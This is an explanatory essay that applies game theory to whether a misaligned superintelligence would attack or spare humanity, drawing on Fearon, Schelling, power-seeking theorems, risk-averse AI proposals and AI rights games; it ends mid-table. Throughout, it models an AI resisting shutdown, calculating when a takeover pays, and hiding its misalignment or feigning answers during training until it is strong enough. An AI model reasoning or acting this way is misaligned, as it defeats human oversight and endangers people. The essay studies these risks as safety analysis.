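# Game theory and a superintelligence's choice to harm or spare humanity

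## What a strategic model assumes, and when a choice about humans is a game

Game theory is the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what other agents choose. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave it its first general form in 1944, and it is now a standard tool in economics, biology and the study of war. Its models describe an actor by what it wants, what it can do and what it expects from others, so the actor doesn't need a human mind. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory*, many theorists want the mathematics to fit any kind of agent, "a person, a bear, a bee, a firm or a country".

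An AI would seem to qualify as a player in a strategic model. A superintelligence, meaning an agent that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, including planning and strategy, might one day choose between harming people and leaving them alone. Diplomats and strategists already have models of attacks, threats and bargains that could naturally be tried on this choice. Those models describe states and armies, which can usually do each other serious damage, and it is unclear whether such models can represent the choice of a party far stronger than its opponent. It is also unclear whether an AI with no rivals, which nobody can threaten, could still have reason to harm humans or to spare them.

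### A small example

A strategic model needs players, the options open to each, a payoff for every combination of options, beliefs about what the players cannot observe, and a rule for choosing. Suppose the players are an AI and humanity, with humanity acting as one party. The AI can attack or leave humans alone. Humans can keep the AI running or try to shut it down. Each side moves without knowing the other's move. The table shows the payoffs for each combination, with the AI's first. The numbers are illustrative.

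| | Humans keep the AI running | Humans try to shut it down |
|---|---|---|
| AI leaves humans alone | 6, 4 | 0, 3 |
| AI attacks | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

The human figures only rank the four outcomes, from best (4) to worst (1). The AI's figures measure how far each outcome serves its goals. This AI is misaligned, meaning its goals give human welfare no weight, or too little to protect it. Payoffs represent utility, which economists have taken to mean whatever an agent's behaviour suggests it consistently acts to make more probable, since Paul Samuelson's definition became standard in the 1950s. A machine can have utility in this sense without having feelings.

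An attack can fail, so its payoff has to be an expected utility, the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. Suppose a successful attack ends in a takeover, the permanent removal of human control, with or without killing humans. A takeover is worth 10 to the AI, defeat is worth 0, and attacking reduces its payoff by C = 1 either way. Against humans who are not trying to shut it down, the AI wins with probability p = 0.5, so an attack is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 − 1 = 4. Against humans who are already trying, p drops to 0.3 and the attack is worth 2. The political scientist James Fearon values war between states the same way in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). In his example, two parties can fight over $100. Fighting costs each of them $20 and each has an even chance of winning the full amount, so war is worth $30 to each.

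The values 6 and 10 also depend on an assumption about time. Rewards mostly arrive as a stream, and the discount factor, δ, is the weight an agent gives to the next period relative to this one. If δ is 0.9, a reward of 0.6 a year is worth 0.6 + 0.54 + 0.486 and so on, which sums to 0.6 / (1 − 0.9) = 6. A takeover that yields 1 a year is worth 10. A less patient AI, with δ at 0.8, would value the two streams at 3 and 5, but the immediate loss from attacking would still be 1.

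The usual decision rule is to take the option with the highest expected utility, given one's beliefs. An AI certain that humans will keep it running does better to leave them alone (a payoff of 6, against 4 for attacking). If it is certain that they will try to shut it down, it does better to attack (2, against 0 for leaving them alone). At even odds both options have an expected utility of 3, so the AI attacks only if it thinks a shutdown attempt is more likely than not.

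Two cells of the table are Nash equilibria, meaning that neither side can gain by changing only its own strategy. In one, the AI leaves humans alone and they keep it running. In the other, the AI attacks while humans try to shut it down, and both sides do worse than in the first. Which equilibrium comes about depends on what each side expects the other to do, not on the payoffs alone.

A stronger AI might win with probability 0.8 against humans who are not trying to shut it down and 0.6 against humans who are. Attacking is then worth 7 to the AI in the first case and 5 in the second, while leaving humans alone is worth 6 and 0. Attacking is now a dominant strategy, meaning that it is best whatever the humans do. In *Causes of War*, a survey of formal models of war, Baliga and Sjöström (2024) call a player with such payoffs, who is sure to attack, a dominant strategy hawk. Humans who can work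 this out will try to shut the AI down, so the AI gets 5 and the humans get 2, although both would prefer peace, which would give them 6 and 4.

### Games and decision problems

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts kicking a rock down a hill with kicking a person down it. With the rock, you need to consider its mass, the slope and your foot. The person may dodge or hit back, perhaps before you have moved. The encyclopedia makes the same contrast with a traveller who must cross a river by one of three bridges. One is safe, one has falling rocks (a 10% chance of death) and one has cobras (20%). The traveller can rank the bridges by their risk because neither rocks nor cobras change their behaviour to mislead him. If an armed pursuer waits on the far bank at whichever bridge she thinks he will use, he can no longer choose by comparing those risks alone. She will expect him at the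 safe bridge, which gives him a reason to use another, but she can foresee that reasoning too.

Choosing a bridge without the pursuer is a decision problem because the result depends only on the chooser and on chance. The pursuer makes it a game, in which each party's best choice depends on what the other chooses.

A looser and more common definition, given in *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory* (Pacuit and Roy, 2025), counts any situation as strategic interaction if each player's outcome depends on the others' choices as well as its own. By that definition, the stronger AI above is still playing a game, because a shutdown attempt lowers its payoff from 7 to 5. But the AI doesn't need to predict what humans will do, because attacking is its best choice whether or not they attempt a shutdown. The narrower definition is the useful one for asking whether an AI harms humans. Under it, the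 situation is a game only if something humans can do would change the AI's best choice. Otherwise the AI faces a decision problem, however much humans stand to lose.

"Something humans can do" includes moves that are not in the table's columns. Suppose that humans could give the stronger AI something worth 2 to it for as long as it left them alone. Peace with the AI running would then be worth 8 to it, more than the 7 from attacking, and its best choice would again depend on what humans do. A modeller who considered only the moves in the two-by-two table would have called the situation a decision problem too soon. Whether either side could trust the other to keep such a deal is a separate problem, which theories of bargaining address.

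The test concerns the choice between harming and sparing humans, not the details of how the AI would carry out an attack. An AI might have to adapt those details to human reactions even if no human reaction could make attacking a mistake, just as a strong chess program adjusts every move to a beginner's play though the result is in no doubt. The test also does not depend on how well the AI predicts people. An AI that could forecast every human decision would still be in a game if a different forecast would lead it to spare them.

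### What Schelling and Fearon wanted to explain

*The Strategy of Conflict*, by the economist Thomas Schelling (1960), is about the use of force held in reserve, as in nuclear deterrence. It takes the word "strategy" from game theory, where it refers to the interdependence of the adversaries' decisions rather than the handling of troops. A deterrent threat works by changing what the other side expects, and it can work only if the two sides have some common interest, even if that is just avoiding mutual disaster. Schelling thought that nearly all conflicts between states involved both common and opposing interests. He thought interests would be completely opposed only in a war of complete extermination, where there is no room for accommodation and his theory "degenerates".

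Game theory itself extends past that limit, because it also covers players with no common interest. The traveller and the pursuer at the river have none, yet each must guess what the other will do. An AI bent on exterminating humans who could still fight back would be in the same position. It would have nothing to bargain over with them, but it would still have to anticipate their moves. Its choice would stop being a game only if humans could not affect it.

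Fearon asked why wars recur even though they harm both sides. If both sides know that fighting will destroy something, both should prefer a settlement that reflects their chances of winning and avoids the destruction. He gave two main explanations for why rational leaders fail to reach one. Leaders have private information about their strength or resolve and incentives to misrepresent it, and they may be unable to commit themselves to the terms. His model assumes two parties that would each lose something by fighting.

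Work in this tradition makes many other simplifications. Baliga and Sjöström list theirs: two unitary actors, a resource divisible in any proportion, no misperceptions or bounded rationality, no trade-off between arms and consumption, and a war that is a costly lottery and ends the game. Other researchers have relaxed each of these. Humanity is not a unitary actor, and a superintelligence might not be as consistent as the models require. Schelling defended the assumption of rational behaviour as productive for building theory, without claiming that people are in fact so cool-headed, and wanted his readers to treat the results as a benchmark.

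In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein applies Fearon's model to AI but deliberately considers only systems with a roughly human level of power. He argues that strategic models would stop being interesting for anything dramatically stronger, just as they don't apply to people who step on ant-hills, because the stronger side loses less by fighting as the disparity in power grows. He is right about the losses from fighting itself, but the winner can also lose whatever the loser would have gone on providing, and that loss need not shrink as the winner gets stronger. The ant-hill comparison leaves out this second loss because people who step on ant-hills weren't relying on the ants for anything.

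### Singletons

The usual definition of "no rivals" comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's concept of a singleton. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines it as a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level". A singleton can prevent any threat, internal or external, to its own existence and supremacy, and it can control the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory. A superintelligent machine would qualify if no other entity could threaten its existence or thwart its plans. A world dictatorship or a democratic world republic could also qualify. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) adds that the first superintelligence might gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead in technology and other means large enough for complete world domination, and could then use it to form a singleton.

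Under this definition, a government of the whole Earth would not be a singleton if independent space colonies or alien civilizations were within its reach. Defeating every human army would therefore not be enough to show that an AI was a singleton. The definition does allow several singletons in one universe if they are too far apart to affect each other.

A singleton may contain many kinds of agents who pursue their own goals, as a liberal state does, and Bostrom holds that singletons could be good, bad or neutral. The concept doesn't imply that the other agents are useless to the one at the top. An AI could be a singleton and still depend on human work, in which case it would have no rivals but would still be in a game with humans.

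### Three balances of power

The test therefore depends on what humans can do to the AI or for it. Schelling's later work *The Diplomacy of Violence* helps sort these possibilities by distinguishing taking something by brute force from coercion, which uses the threat of pain to make someone else act. Killing American Indians because they were in the way, or because somebody wanted their land, was brute force in his sense, while killing some to make the others behave was coercion. Brute force can accomplish only what "requires no collaboration". For example, a fighter can disable a man with a blow, but to get him to jail he needs a hold that leaves the man able to walk.

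In the first case, humans can still win or do damage. They might shut the AI down, destroy things it wants, or at least make a takeover harder. This case includes both the AI in the table and its stronger version. The AI has to consider what humans will do, and they have some chance of deterring it or of giving it something in return for sparing them. An AI that only suspected that humans had a hidden way to shut it down would have to reason in much the same way, because its best choice depends on what it believes about them.

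Humans might instead be unable to resist but still be useful to the AI. Suppose killing everyone carries no risk and is worth 10 to the AI, while keeping humans alive is worth 12 if they work for it and 7 if they refuse. The better option then depends on whether humans are willing to work, so the situation passes the test. Humans still have little leverage, because refusing would get them killed. Each person alone may have even less. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a monopoly with many customers can set its price without game theory as long as no customer buys enough to have leverage over it. A superintelligence might ignore a single worker just as easily, in which case human labour would give people influence only if they could withhold it together.

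In the remaining case, humans can neither resist nor contribute. The encyclopedia's contrast between the rock and the person allows for this, since a person who is unconscious or bound can't dodge any more than the rock can. If killing everyone is worth 10 to the AI and sparing them is worth 9, whatever humans do, the AI faces a decision problem and kills them. If sparing them is worth 11 instead, it spares them, even though humans are just as powerless. Great power removes humans' influence over the choice, but which choice the AI makes still depends on its goals and on how much it would give up, by the standard of those goals, if it left humans alive with the resources they need.

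## When attacking has the higher expected value for the AI

If an AI treats the risk of shutdown as a matter of chance, like the falling rocks at the traveller's bridge, its choice becomes a decision problem. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (Saklakov, 2026) models a misaligned AI this way, giving it a choice between working under human control for as long as humans let it and taking control from them at once. The model leaves a lot out, and adding some of it back changes the answer.

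### The incentive to attack

Time is divided into periods, which could be days or months. The AI earns a reward r in every period in which it operates. After each period, humans shut it down for good with probability h. As before, δ is the discount factor.

An AI that cooperates collects r in the current period. It collects the next reward only if it is still running, which has probability 1 − h, so that reward is worth δ(1 − h)r today. The one after that is worth δ²(1 − h)²r, and so on. Each term is δ(1 − h) times the one before it, and the stream sums to:

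value of cooperating = r / (1 − δ(1 − h))

An AI that attacks spends the current period on the takeover. It earns nothing in that period and pays the one-off cost C. From the next period on it collects r for ever, with no risk of shutdown, and that stream is worth δr + δ²r + δ³r and so on:

value of attacking = −C + δr / (1 − δ)

The incentive to attack is the second value minus the first:

incentive = −C + δr / (1 − δ) − r / (1 − δ(1 − h))

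The AI attacks if its incentive, the value of attacking minus the value of cooperating, is positive. In Saklakov's main example, the discount factor δ is 0.99 and the risk of shutdown in each period, h, is 0.01. With the reward per period, r, set to 1 so that costs are measured in periods of reward, cooperating is worth 1 / 0.0199 = 50.25 and attacking is worth 99 − C, where C is the cost of attacking. Attacking has the higher value if C is below 48.75, so this AI would give up nearly 49 periods of reward to remove a 1% risk of shutdown per period. At a cost of 50, its incentive is −1.25 and it cooperates.

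An AI with δ at 0.9 and a 10% risk of shutdown has a much lower limit on the cost it will accept, 9 − 5.26 = 3.74, so it attacks at a cost of 3 but not at a cost of 5. Its limit is lower even though its risk of shutdown is ten times higher, because it cares less about the future rewards that a shutdown would take away. Even a free attack gives up one period's reward, so an impatient enough AI would not attack. When C is zero, the AI attacks only if δ exceeds (1 − √h) / (1 − h), which is about 0.91 if h is 1%.

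Saklakov also models an aligned AI, one whose goals penalise harming or disobeying humans, by making C enormous. The incentive is then negative whatever the other numbers are. This follows directly from the assumption, so the interesting results are those for misaligned AIs.

### A takeover that can fail

The 48.75 figure depends on a takeover that always succeeds. If the AI instead wins with probability p, and gets nothing after a failure because humans shut it down, attacking is worth −C + pδr / (1 − δ), since the AI loses C in either case. With δ at 0.99, h at 0.01 and C at 1, this equals 99p − 1, which exceeds the 50.25 from cooperating only if p is above about 0.52. At p = 0.5, the AI wouldn't give up even one period of reward to attack, though it would give up 48 for a certain takeover.

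The required chance of success depends heavily on how likely a shutdown is. The table keeps δ at 0.99 and C at 1.

| Chance of shutdown per period (h) | Value of cooperating | Lowest p at which attacking pays |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | never pays |
| 0.1% | 91.0 | 0.93 |
| 1% | 50.3 | 0.52 |
| 5% | 16.8 | 0.18 |
| 10% | 9.2 | 0.10 |

If shutdown is rare, an AI attacks only when it is close to certain of winning, but if humans are quick to shut systems down, it may try a takeover that will probably fail, because it has little to lose. Developers therefore have a reason to worry about threatening an AI with shutdown while it has a fair chance of resisting. But the table isn't enough to decide how readily they should use the off switch, because a shutdown also removes a dangerous AI, and h would in practice depend on what humans expect the AI to do. Saklakov adds a two-player matrix for that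 last problem, which is part of the theory of first strikes.

Timing also matters more once failure is possible. In the original model, the AI attacks immediately or never, since nothing changes between periods and waiting only exposes it to more risk. Saklakov notes that this would no longer hold if waiting made an attack more likely to succeed or reduced what the AI would lose by attacking. Suppose an AI has a 60% chance of winning now and a 95% chance in ten periods, with the other numbers as before. Attacking now is worth 58.4, never attacking is worth 50.3, and cooperating for ten periods before attacking is worth about 85, even allowing for the roughly 10% chance that humans shut it down first. Its cooperation during those periods would not be evidence that it would keep cooperating.

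*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) makes the same point about AIs that want to preserve themselves. An AI weaker than humans would have reason to hide its goals, and a deal with it would probably last only until it could take over.

### A takeover that brings more than safety

If humans would never shut the AI down, h is zero, and the two reward streams in Saklakov's formula differ only by the reward that the AI misses while attacking. The incentive to attack becomes −C − r, which is negative for any AI with a positive reward, however patient it is, so the AI would never attack.

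This seemingly reassuring result arises because the model omits the land, energy, factories and computers that humans control and that an AI might want for its own purposes. The AI earns the same r per period before and after the takeover, so it can gain only safety from shutdown.

Letting the reward after a takeover be R per period instead of r fixes this. With δ at 0.99, C and r at 1, and no risk of shutdown, an attack that is certain to succeed then has the higher expected value if R is above about 1.02. A gain of just over 2% is enough because it is permanent. If R is 10, attacking has the higher expected value at any chance of success above about 10%. An AI could then have a strong reason to attack even if nobody had ever threatened it, and a credible promise never to shut it down would remove only one of its motives. R could also be lower than r if the AI relied on work that humans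 would no longer do after a takeover.

Whether attacking has the higher expected value depends on how much more an AI could achieve by controlling the whole world than with what humans allow it. That difference depends on the AI's goals. Because nobody knows what those goals would be, some researchers study what most possible goals have in common.

### Do most goals favour power?

Saklakov claims that for almost all reward functions, a misaligned AI has a positive incentive to take over sooner or later. (A reward function assigns a reward to each state of the world that an agent can be in.) His own numbers contradict this, because the AI with δ at 0.99 has an ordinary reward function and does not attack at a cost of 50. Almost any agent that gets reward from running would prefer to stay on if it lost nothing by doing so, but it might not go to war to stay on.

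The claim rests on theorems by Alexander Turner and co-authors, which Turner includes in his doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022). The theorems try to make precise an older idea, instrumental convergence, which Stephen Omohundro and Bostrom proposed informally. Some things, such as survival and resources, are useful for a very wide range of final goals, so we might predict that an agent will pursue them even if we don't know its final goal.

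Turner studies Markov decision processes in which an agent moves between a finite number of states and collects a reward that depends on its current state. An optimal policy is a rule for choosing actions that maximizes the discounted sum of those rewards. Turner proves that, in environments with certain symmetries, most reward functions have an optimal policy that keeps the agent's options open. In particular, most have one that avoids deactivation.

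A small example shows how the counting works without assuming anything about what the agent wants. Suppose that an agent can either switch off for ever or stay on and then settle permanently in one of three other states. Four different rewards can be assigned to these four final states in 24 ways, and the "off" state gets the highest reward in 6 of them. In the other 18, a sufficiently patient agent does best by staying on. If staying on led to 99 possible final states instead of three, it would be the better choice for 99% of the assignments.

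"Most" here refers to a share of all possible reward functions. Developers don't choose reward functions at random, and training might favour the minority that don't lead to power-seeking, or might favour the majority even more strongly. The theorem also concerns optimal policies, which real systems may be far from following. Turner partly addresses this in a later chapter by extending the results to a wide class of other decision-making procedures and showing that the share of settings that lead to power-seeking grows with the amount of power at stake. The theorems don't model a war, the chance of losing one, or harm to humans. Turner also estimates a chance of about 70% that unaligned AI will wipe out humanity within fifty years, but he says that the thesis doesn't lay out the full case for it.

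*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney 2025) summarises criticisms published in 2024 by two philosophers, J. Dmitri Gallow and David Thorstad. Gallow accepts that some instrumental goals are convergent but doesn't think that seeking power is one of them. Thorstad argues that the formal results don't show what their authors think they show, and that they don't strongly support fears of catastrophe. Both philosophers argue that nobody has yet given good grounds for thinking that AIs will seek power by default, but neither claims to have proved that AIs won't.

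Tarsney agrees that the existing theorems are too narrow to establish the general claim. They assume that the agent's goal is a sum of separate rewards over time, and they make strong assumptions about its environment. One earlier theorem, for example, applies to an agent that allocates resources among separate regions according to fixed rules. Tarsney tries to recover what is right in the general claim using weaker assumptions. His agent faces a finite decision tree of choices and chance events, and can have any utility function over the final outcomes. To represent ignorance of the agent's goals, he treats the utility function as random, with no outcome favoured in advance and no possible function excluded.

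Tarsney shows that power, under several definitions, is a convergent instrumental goal, but that this fact often doesn't help predict what an agent will do. If an agent must choose between controlling a country's laboratories and controlling its ports, for example, we may not be able to say which option gives it more power until we know its goals. The prediction is better when one option offers absolute or nearly absolute power, because an agent that can bring about any outcome it likes can do at least as well as it could in any other position, whatever its goals.

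Takeover by a superintelligence would be such an option, so this partial defence applies best to the case considered here. Tarsney says that it still covers only one premise of the argument for catastrophe, and he is unsure how much weight the whole argument deserves. An AI that attacks also has only a chance of gaining absolute power. Suppose that takeover gives an AI its best possible outcome, that failure gives it the worst, and that the value of cooperation is equally likely to fall anywhere between the two. Attacking is then the better choice for only 10% of possible goals if the chance of success is 10%, but for 99% of them if the chance is 99%. The assumption about cooperation is arbitrary, but the example shows why counting goals can't replace an estimate of p.

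### How attitudes to risk change the answer

For a single choice, an AI attacks if its chance of success exceeds

(value of cooperating − value of failure) / (value of success − value of failure).

These values are utilities, and utility need not rise in proportion to resources. Suppose that cooperation yields 1 unit of resources, takeover yields 1,000,000 and failure yields none. An AI with linear utility, for which twice the resources are twice as good, attacks if its chance of success is above one in a million. A second AI, whose utility from x units is x / (x + 1), gets 0.5 from one unit and 0.999999 from a million, so it needs a chance of success just over 50% before it attacks. The two AIs may want the same thing, and both may be completely wrong about the value of human life, but one unit gives the second AI half the utility it could ever have.

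Carl Shulman applied this comparison to AI early on, in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks* (2010). He argues that convergent drives are less dangerous in an AI that might be able to threaten humanity but can't be confident of winning, because such an AI is less likely to succeed and has less motive to attack rather than cooperate. He suggests building systems whose demands take few resources to satisfy, and making credible commitments that narrow the gap between what an AI gets from cooperation and what it would get from successful aggression. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* similarly proposes that developers satisfy an AI's unintended preferences when doing so takes few resources, since refusing gives the AI a needless reason for conflict. It says developers should do this only if the AI hasn't been caught behaving dangerously,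 and if it doesn't make the AI much less useful or risk giving it more ambitious goals.

Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), by Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill, proposes training AIs to be averse to risk in resources, so that developers could pay even misaligned ones to cooperate. Their preferred utility function over wealth w, in dollars, is 1 − e^(−0.01w), which rises quickly at first and never exceeds 1. If an AI with this function gives a takeover a 50% chance of success and gives humans only a 51% chance of paying what they promise, an offer of $394 is enough to make it prefer cooperation. That sum has a utility of about 0.98, so a 51% chance of receiving it has an expected utility just over 0.5, while a 50% chance of getting the entire universe has an expected utility of at most 0.5. With future payments discounted at 10% a year, the offer is equivalent to about 10 cents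 a day. An AI with linear utility and the same beliefs would require 98% of the universe.

The plan can work across a wide range of risk aversion. If the coefficient in the exponent is 0.000001 instead of 0.01, the necessary offer rises to $3.94 million, which might still be cheap for the labour of a very capable system. But if the AI is much more risk-averse than in the original example, it might steal $10 with a 99% chance of success rather than accept a 51% chance of $394.

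Risk aversion favours cooperation only if cooperation is the safer option. In Saklakov's model it is the riskier one, because the AI could be shut down at any time while a takeover always works. Suppose that cooperating gives an AI an even chance of 100 units or nothing, and that a takeover is certain to succeed but leaves it with only 40 units after losses. An AI with linear utility cooperates, since the expected 50 units are more than 40. An AI with utility x / (x + 1) attacks, since a sure 40 units give it 0.98 and the gamble gives it only 0.50. Forethought's plan therefore works only for an AI that thinks payment for cooperating is more likely than success in rebelling, and making AIs more risk-averse does not remove this requirement.

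### Whether training can produce the right attitude

An AI might also fail to acquire the intended risk aversion. Developers can train it on small gambles, but they can't safely offer it a real chance to take over the world. In *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*, Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B, a small language model, to make risk-averse choices at low stakes and then asked it about much higher stakes. According to Forethought, the risk aversion carried over substantially, though imperfectly, to astronomical stakes.

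Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, tried a less direct method on two Qwen and two Gemma models. They wrote a short first-person description of a risk-averse character, gave it to one copy of a model, and trained a second copy to respond in the same way without seeing the description. They then used questions like those of Zhang and colleagues. In one, an agent with $70,000 in the bank chooses between an 86% chance of gaining $28,000 and a 78% chance of gaining $890,000, and loses everything if the gamble fails. The first option is the risk-averse answer because it has the smaller chance of ruin.

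The Gemma models came close to matching the copy that had the description in its prompt, while the Qwen models improved early and then levelled off. The ranking changed when Dhoot and colleagues changed the format of the questions. The best Qwen models chose the intended action 90% and 95% of the time, against 46–57% for versions trained directly on the original type of question, but on the Gemma models direct training did as well or better. Some of the directly trained models put their entire budget on the gamble when they were no longer given a list of options, which suggests that they had learned a way of answering questions rather than a general attitude to risk. The larger Gemma model was instead too cautious on every question designed to test its exact degree of risk aversion.

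Training also had the side effect of making all four models more inclined to prefer immediate rewards. This preference corresponds to a lower δ in Saklakov's formula, which makes attacking less attractive, so the change might not be harmful in itself. But it shows that developers who change one attitude could unintentionally change another.

These experiments measure what models choose in hypothetical gambles. An AI that already wanted vast resources, and understood that it was in training, could give the risk-averse answers to get through it. Forethought accepts that such an AI would rebel once deployed if it had a reasonable chance, but argues that risk aversion should be easier to instil than good values. Developers can easily check whether an AI has picked the right gamble, and many different goals are compatible with risk aversion, so the training can succeed even if the AI ends up with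 goals its developers never intended.

Even perfect training might not be enough to make a superintelligence choose payment over attack. An AI that was 99.9% sure of winning would accept payment only if it was more than 99.9% sure that humans would pay. Forethought concedes that extremely powerful AIs may not meet this condition, and is more hopeful about weaker AIs that come earlier. Humans could pay those AIs to admit that they are misaligned, or to help with research on making their successors safe.

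A reader of Forethought's newsletter objected that making AIs risk-averse would eliminate warning shots, the failed rebellions that might alert people to the danger, because a risk-averse AI would rebel only when nobody could stop it. The reply was that an AI that took the money and revealed its misalignment would also be a warning, without the damage. That seems right, but an AI that expects to be much stronger soon may do better by hiding its misalignment.

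## First strikes and threats between humans and an AI

Saklakov's incentive formula treats the chance of shutdown as fixed, but humans who fear an attack will be quicker to shut an AI down, which gives the AI more reason to attack first. Schelling called this problem the reciprocal fear of surprise attack. In his example from *The Strategy of Conflict*, a householder goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets a burglar who also has one. Both would be happy for the burglar to leave. But the burglar may shoot because he thinks the householder is about to, or because he thinks the householder expects him to shoot, and the householder can reason the same way.

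In what political scientists call a security dilemma, the steps one state takes to make itself safer make others less safe, and they respond in kind. Robert Jervis argued in 1978 that the dilemma is worst when attacking is easier than defending and when nobody can tell defensive preparations from offensive ones. Both conditions could hold between humans and an AI. A reliable off switch protects humans and threatens the AI. If the AI hid copies of itself on other computers, they would protect it from shutdown but also help it attack. Mossakowski and Grass (2026), in *The Possibility of Artificial Intelligence Becoming a Subject and the Alignment Problem*, endorse Totschnig's argument that efforts to control an AI might therefore bring about the catastrophe they are meant to prevent. Even a short period in which each side could badly hurt the other might push them into war.

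### Why both sides would attack under present law

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) present what they believe is the first formal game between humans and AIs. It covers only moderately powerful AIs, meaning those with roughly human-level ability, with a wide margin on either side. Humans can reliably control weaker AIs, while more powerful ones could reliably overpower humanity. A moderately powerful AI has some chance of escaping human control but also has something to lose in a fight.

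Each side can attack the other or ignore it. An attack is anything that stops the other side from pursuing its goals, so shutting down or retraining the AI counts as a human attack. Both sides aim for a permanent result, because a limited attack invites reprisals. For example, an AI that killed only the chief executive who tried to switch it off would soon face a much larger coalition.

| | Humans attack | Humans ignore the AI |
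|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1000, 1000 | 5000, 0 |
| AI ignores humans | 0, 5000 | 3000, 3000 |

If humans attack, the AI gets 1000 by attacking and 0 by ignoring them. If humans ignore it, the AI gets 5000 by attacking and 3000 by ignoring them. Attacking is therefore the dominant strategy for the AI and, by the same comparison, for humans. The game is a prisoner's dilemma, since mutual attack is the only Nash equilibrium but both sides would get three times as much from peace.

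Only the order of the payoffs matters here, and that order follows from four assumptions: a successful attacker gains resources the other side would have used, fighting destroys some of those resources, attacking is better than being attacked, and two attacks destroy more than one does.

Salib and Goldstein attribute the payoffs to the law. An AI is the property of the company that made it, and the company may delete or retrain it at will. The company has good reason to, since an AI whose goals overlap 40% with its owner's is worth much less to the owner than a replacement whose goals overlap 80%. If the AI resists, the police, the courts and eventually the army will take the owner's side. The company gets the benefit of shutting the AI down, but everyone shares the risk that it retaliates. The AI has no lawful way to keep pursuing its goals.

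The human payoffs are easier to dispute than the AI's. Humans get more from an unopposed attack than from peace because an AI they ignore does no work for them and takes up computers they could use for other things. In the first table above, by contrast, humans preferred to keep a peaceful AI running because it was useful to them. Salib and Goldstein accept that other models are reasonable, and say they chose the prisoner's dilemma partly because it is the hardest to escape.

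### How one payoff changes the game

Suppose an unopposed attack brings the attacker 2500 instead of 5000, perhaps because the war would wreck factories and computers that the winner wants. If humans ignore the AI, it now gets 3000 from peace and only 2500 from attacking. If humans attack, the AI still does better by attacking too. The same is true for humans, so each side does best by matching the other, and mutual peace and mutual attack are both equilibria. This is called an assurance game, or stag hunt.

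Each side now attacks only if it thinks the other is more than one-third likely to attack. (At exactly one third, both options have an expected payoff of 2000.) Schelling's fear can raise the estimate above that threshold. Suppose each side thinks there is a 20% chance that its opponent would attack in any circumstances. That alone wouldn't make either side attack. But if each also thinks that an opponent who prefers peace has a 20% chance of attacking out of fear, the total chance of an attack is 20% plus a fifth of the remaining 80%, or 36%. This is above one third, so both sides attack, even if both wanted peace.

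The payoff has to change for both sides. If it falls to 2500 for the AI but stays at 5000 for humans, attacking is still the dominant strategy for humans. The AI can work this out, so it attacks as well. Designing an AI that prefers peace to conquest would therefore not be enough if humans still stood to gain by destroying it.

Reassurance is useless in a prisoner's dilemma. An AI that was certain humans would never attack would still attack to get the payoff of 5000, so the only remedy is to make peace worth more or attack worth less. In an assurance game, the payoffs already support peace, but the players lack confidence that the other side will keep it. Inspections, open communication, time to check whether an alarm is false, and protection against a first strike can all help. If a side that kept the peace and was attacked still got 800 instead of 0, because it had backups the attacker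 couldn't reach, peace would be its better choice as long as the chance of attack was below 71%, rather than 33%. The difference between the games matters because humans who reduced their defenses to reassure an AI in a prisoner's dilemma would be attacked and get 0.

### When peace can be an equilibrium

Saklakov also models the confrontation as a matrix, but describes most of the payoffs in words. Humans either trust the AI or try to shut it down first, and the AI either cooperates or fights. The AI's payoff is again listed first.

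| | Humans trust the AI | Humans pre-empt |
|---|---|---|
| AI cooperates | high, high | 0, moderate |
| AI fights | value of a takeover, very low | low, low |

One argument is that peace can be an equilibrium if the AI would lose by attacking humans who trust it. On this argument, if the AI would break even or gain by attacking, no stable peace exists and conflict is inevitable.

Saklakov's claim about a negative incentive is correct. A trusted AI does best to cooperate, and humans do best to trust an AI that will cooperate. But the same game can also have an equilibrium in which humans strike first and the AI fights, since an AI that expects humans to strike may have nothing to lose by fighting. A negative incentive makes peace possible but doesn't guarantee it. Humans would also have to know that the incentive was negative. Saklakov assumes they do, but he argues elsewhere in the paper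 that working out a complex AI's incentive may be computationally intractable. If so, humans might attack an AI that had no wish to fight.

When the incentive is positive, trust and cooperation cannot be an equilibrium, because the AI would take advantage of the trust, but this doesn't mean that both sides must attack. Saklakov calls pre-emption the dominant strategy for humans, but by his own payoffs they would do better to trust an AI that was going to cooperate. An AI that humans are about to shut down gets 0 if it gives in, so it fights only if fighting is worth at least 0. Saklakov calls that value "low" without saying how low. If a hopeless fight loses the AI one unit and gains it nothing, one side would want to switch from any fixed pair of moves, so the only equilibrium is for both to randomize. With the numbers from his main example and the same loss from attacking, humans would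 pre-empt about 98% of the time, so his pessimism is still warranted despite the gap in his proof. His claim also fails if the incentive is exactly zero, because neither side would then gain by abandoning peace, though that peace would be fragile.

A bigger problem is that his value of cooperating includes the usual risk of shutdown in every period, even in the column where humans trust the AI. If trusting the AI means not shutting it down, his formula gives every AI a negative incentive, as the previous section showed, and peace would always be an equilibrium by his criterion. Humans could in principle reassure an AI that wants only to avoid shutdown, because it is in an assurance game. But an AI that wants a takeover for reasons beyond safety may attack even humans who trust it, and reassuring it only makes its attack easier.

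### A right to stay running

Salib and Goldstein consider a package of basic negative rights that might reduce conflict driven by an AI's fear of shutdown. These rights would forbid owners to delete an AI permanently or, in a stronger version, to alter its goals without its consent. Owners could still make the AI work for them all day. They could also give nearly all its computers to a more obedient successor without deleting it. In this version of the game, humans' hostile option is to exploit the AI instead of destroying it, and the AI either attacks or obeys.

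| | Humans exploit the AI | Humans ignore the AI |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1000, 1000 | 5000, 0 |
| AI obeys | 1500, 3500 | 3000, 3000 |

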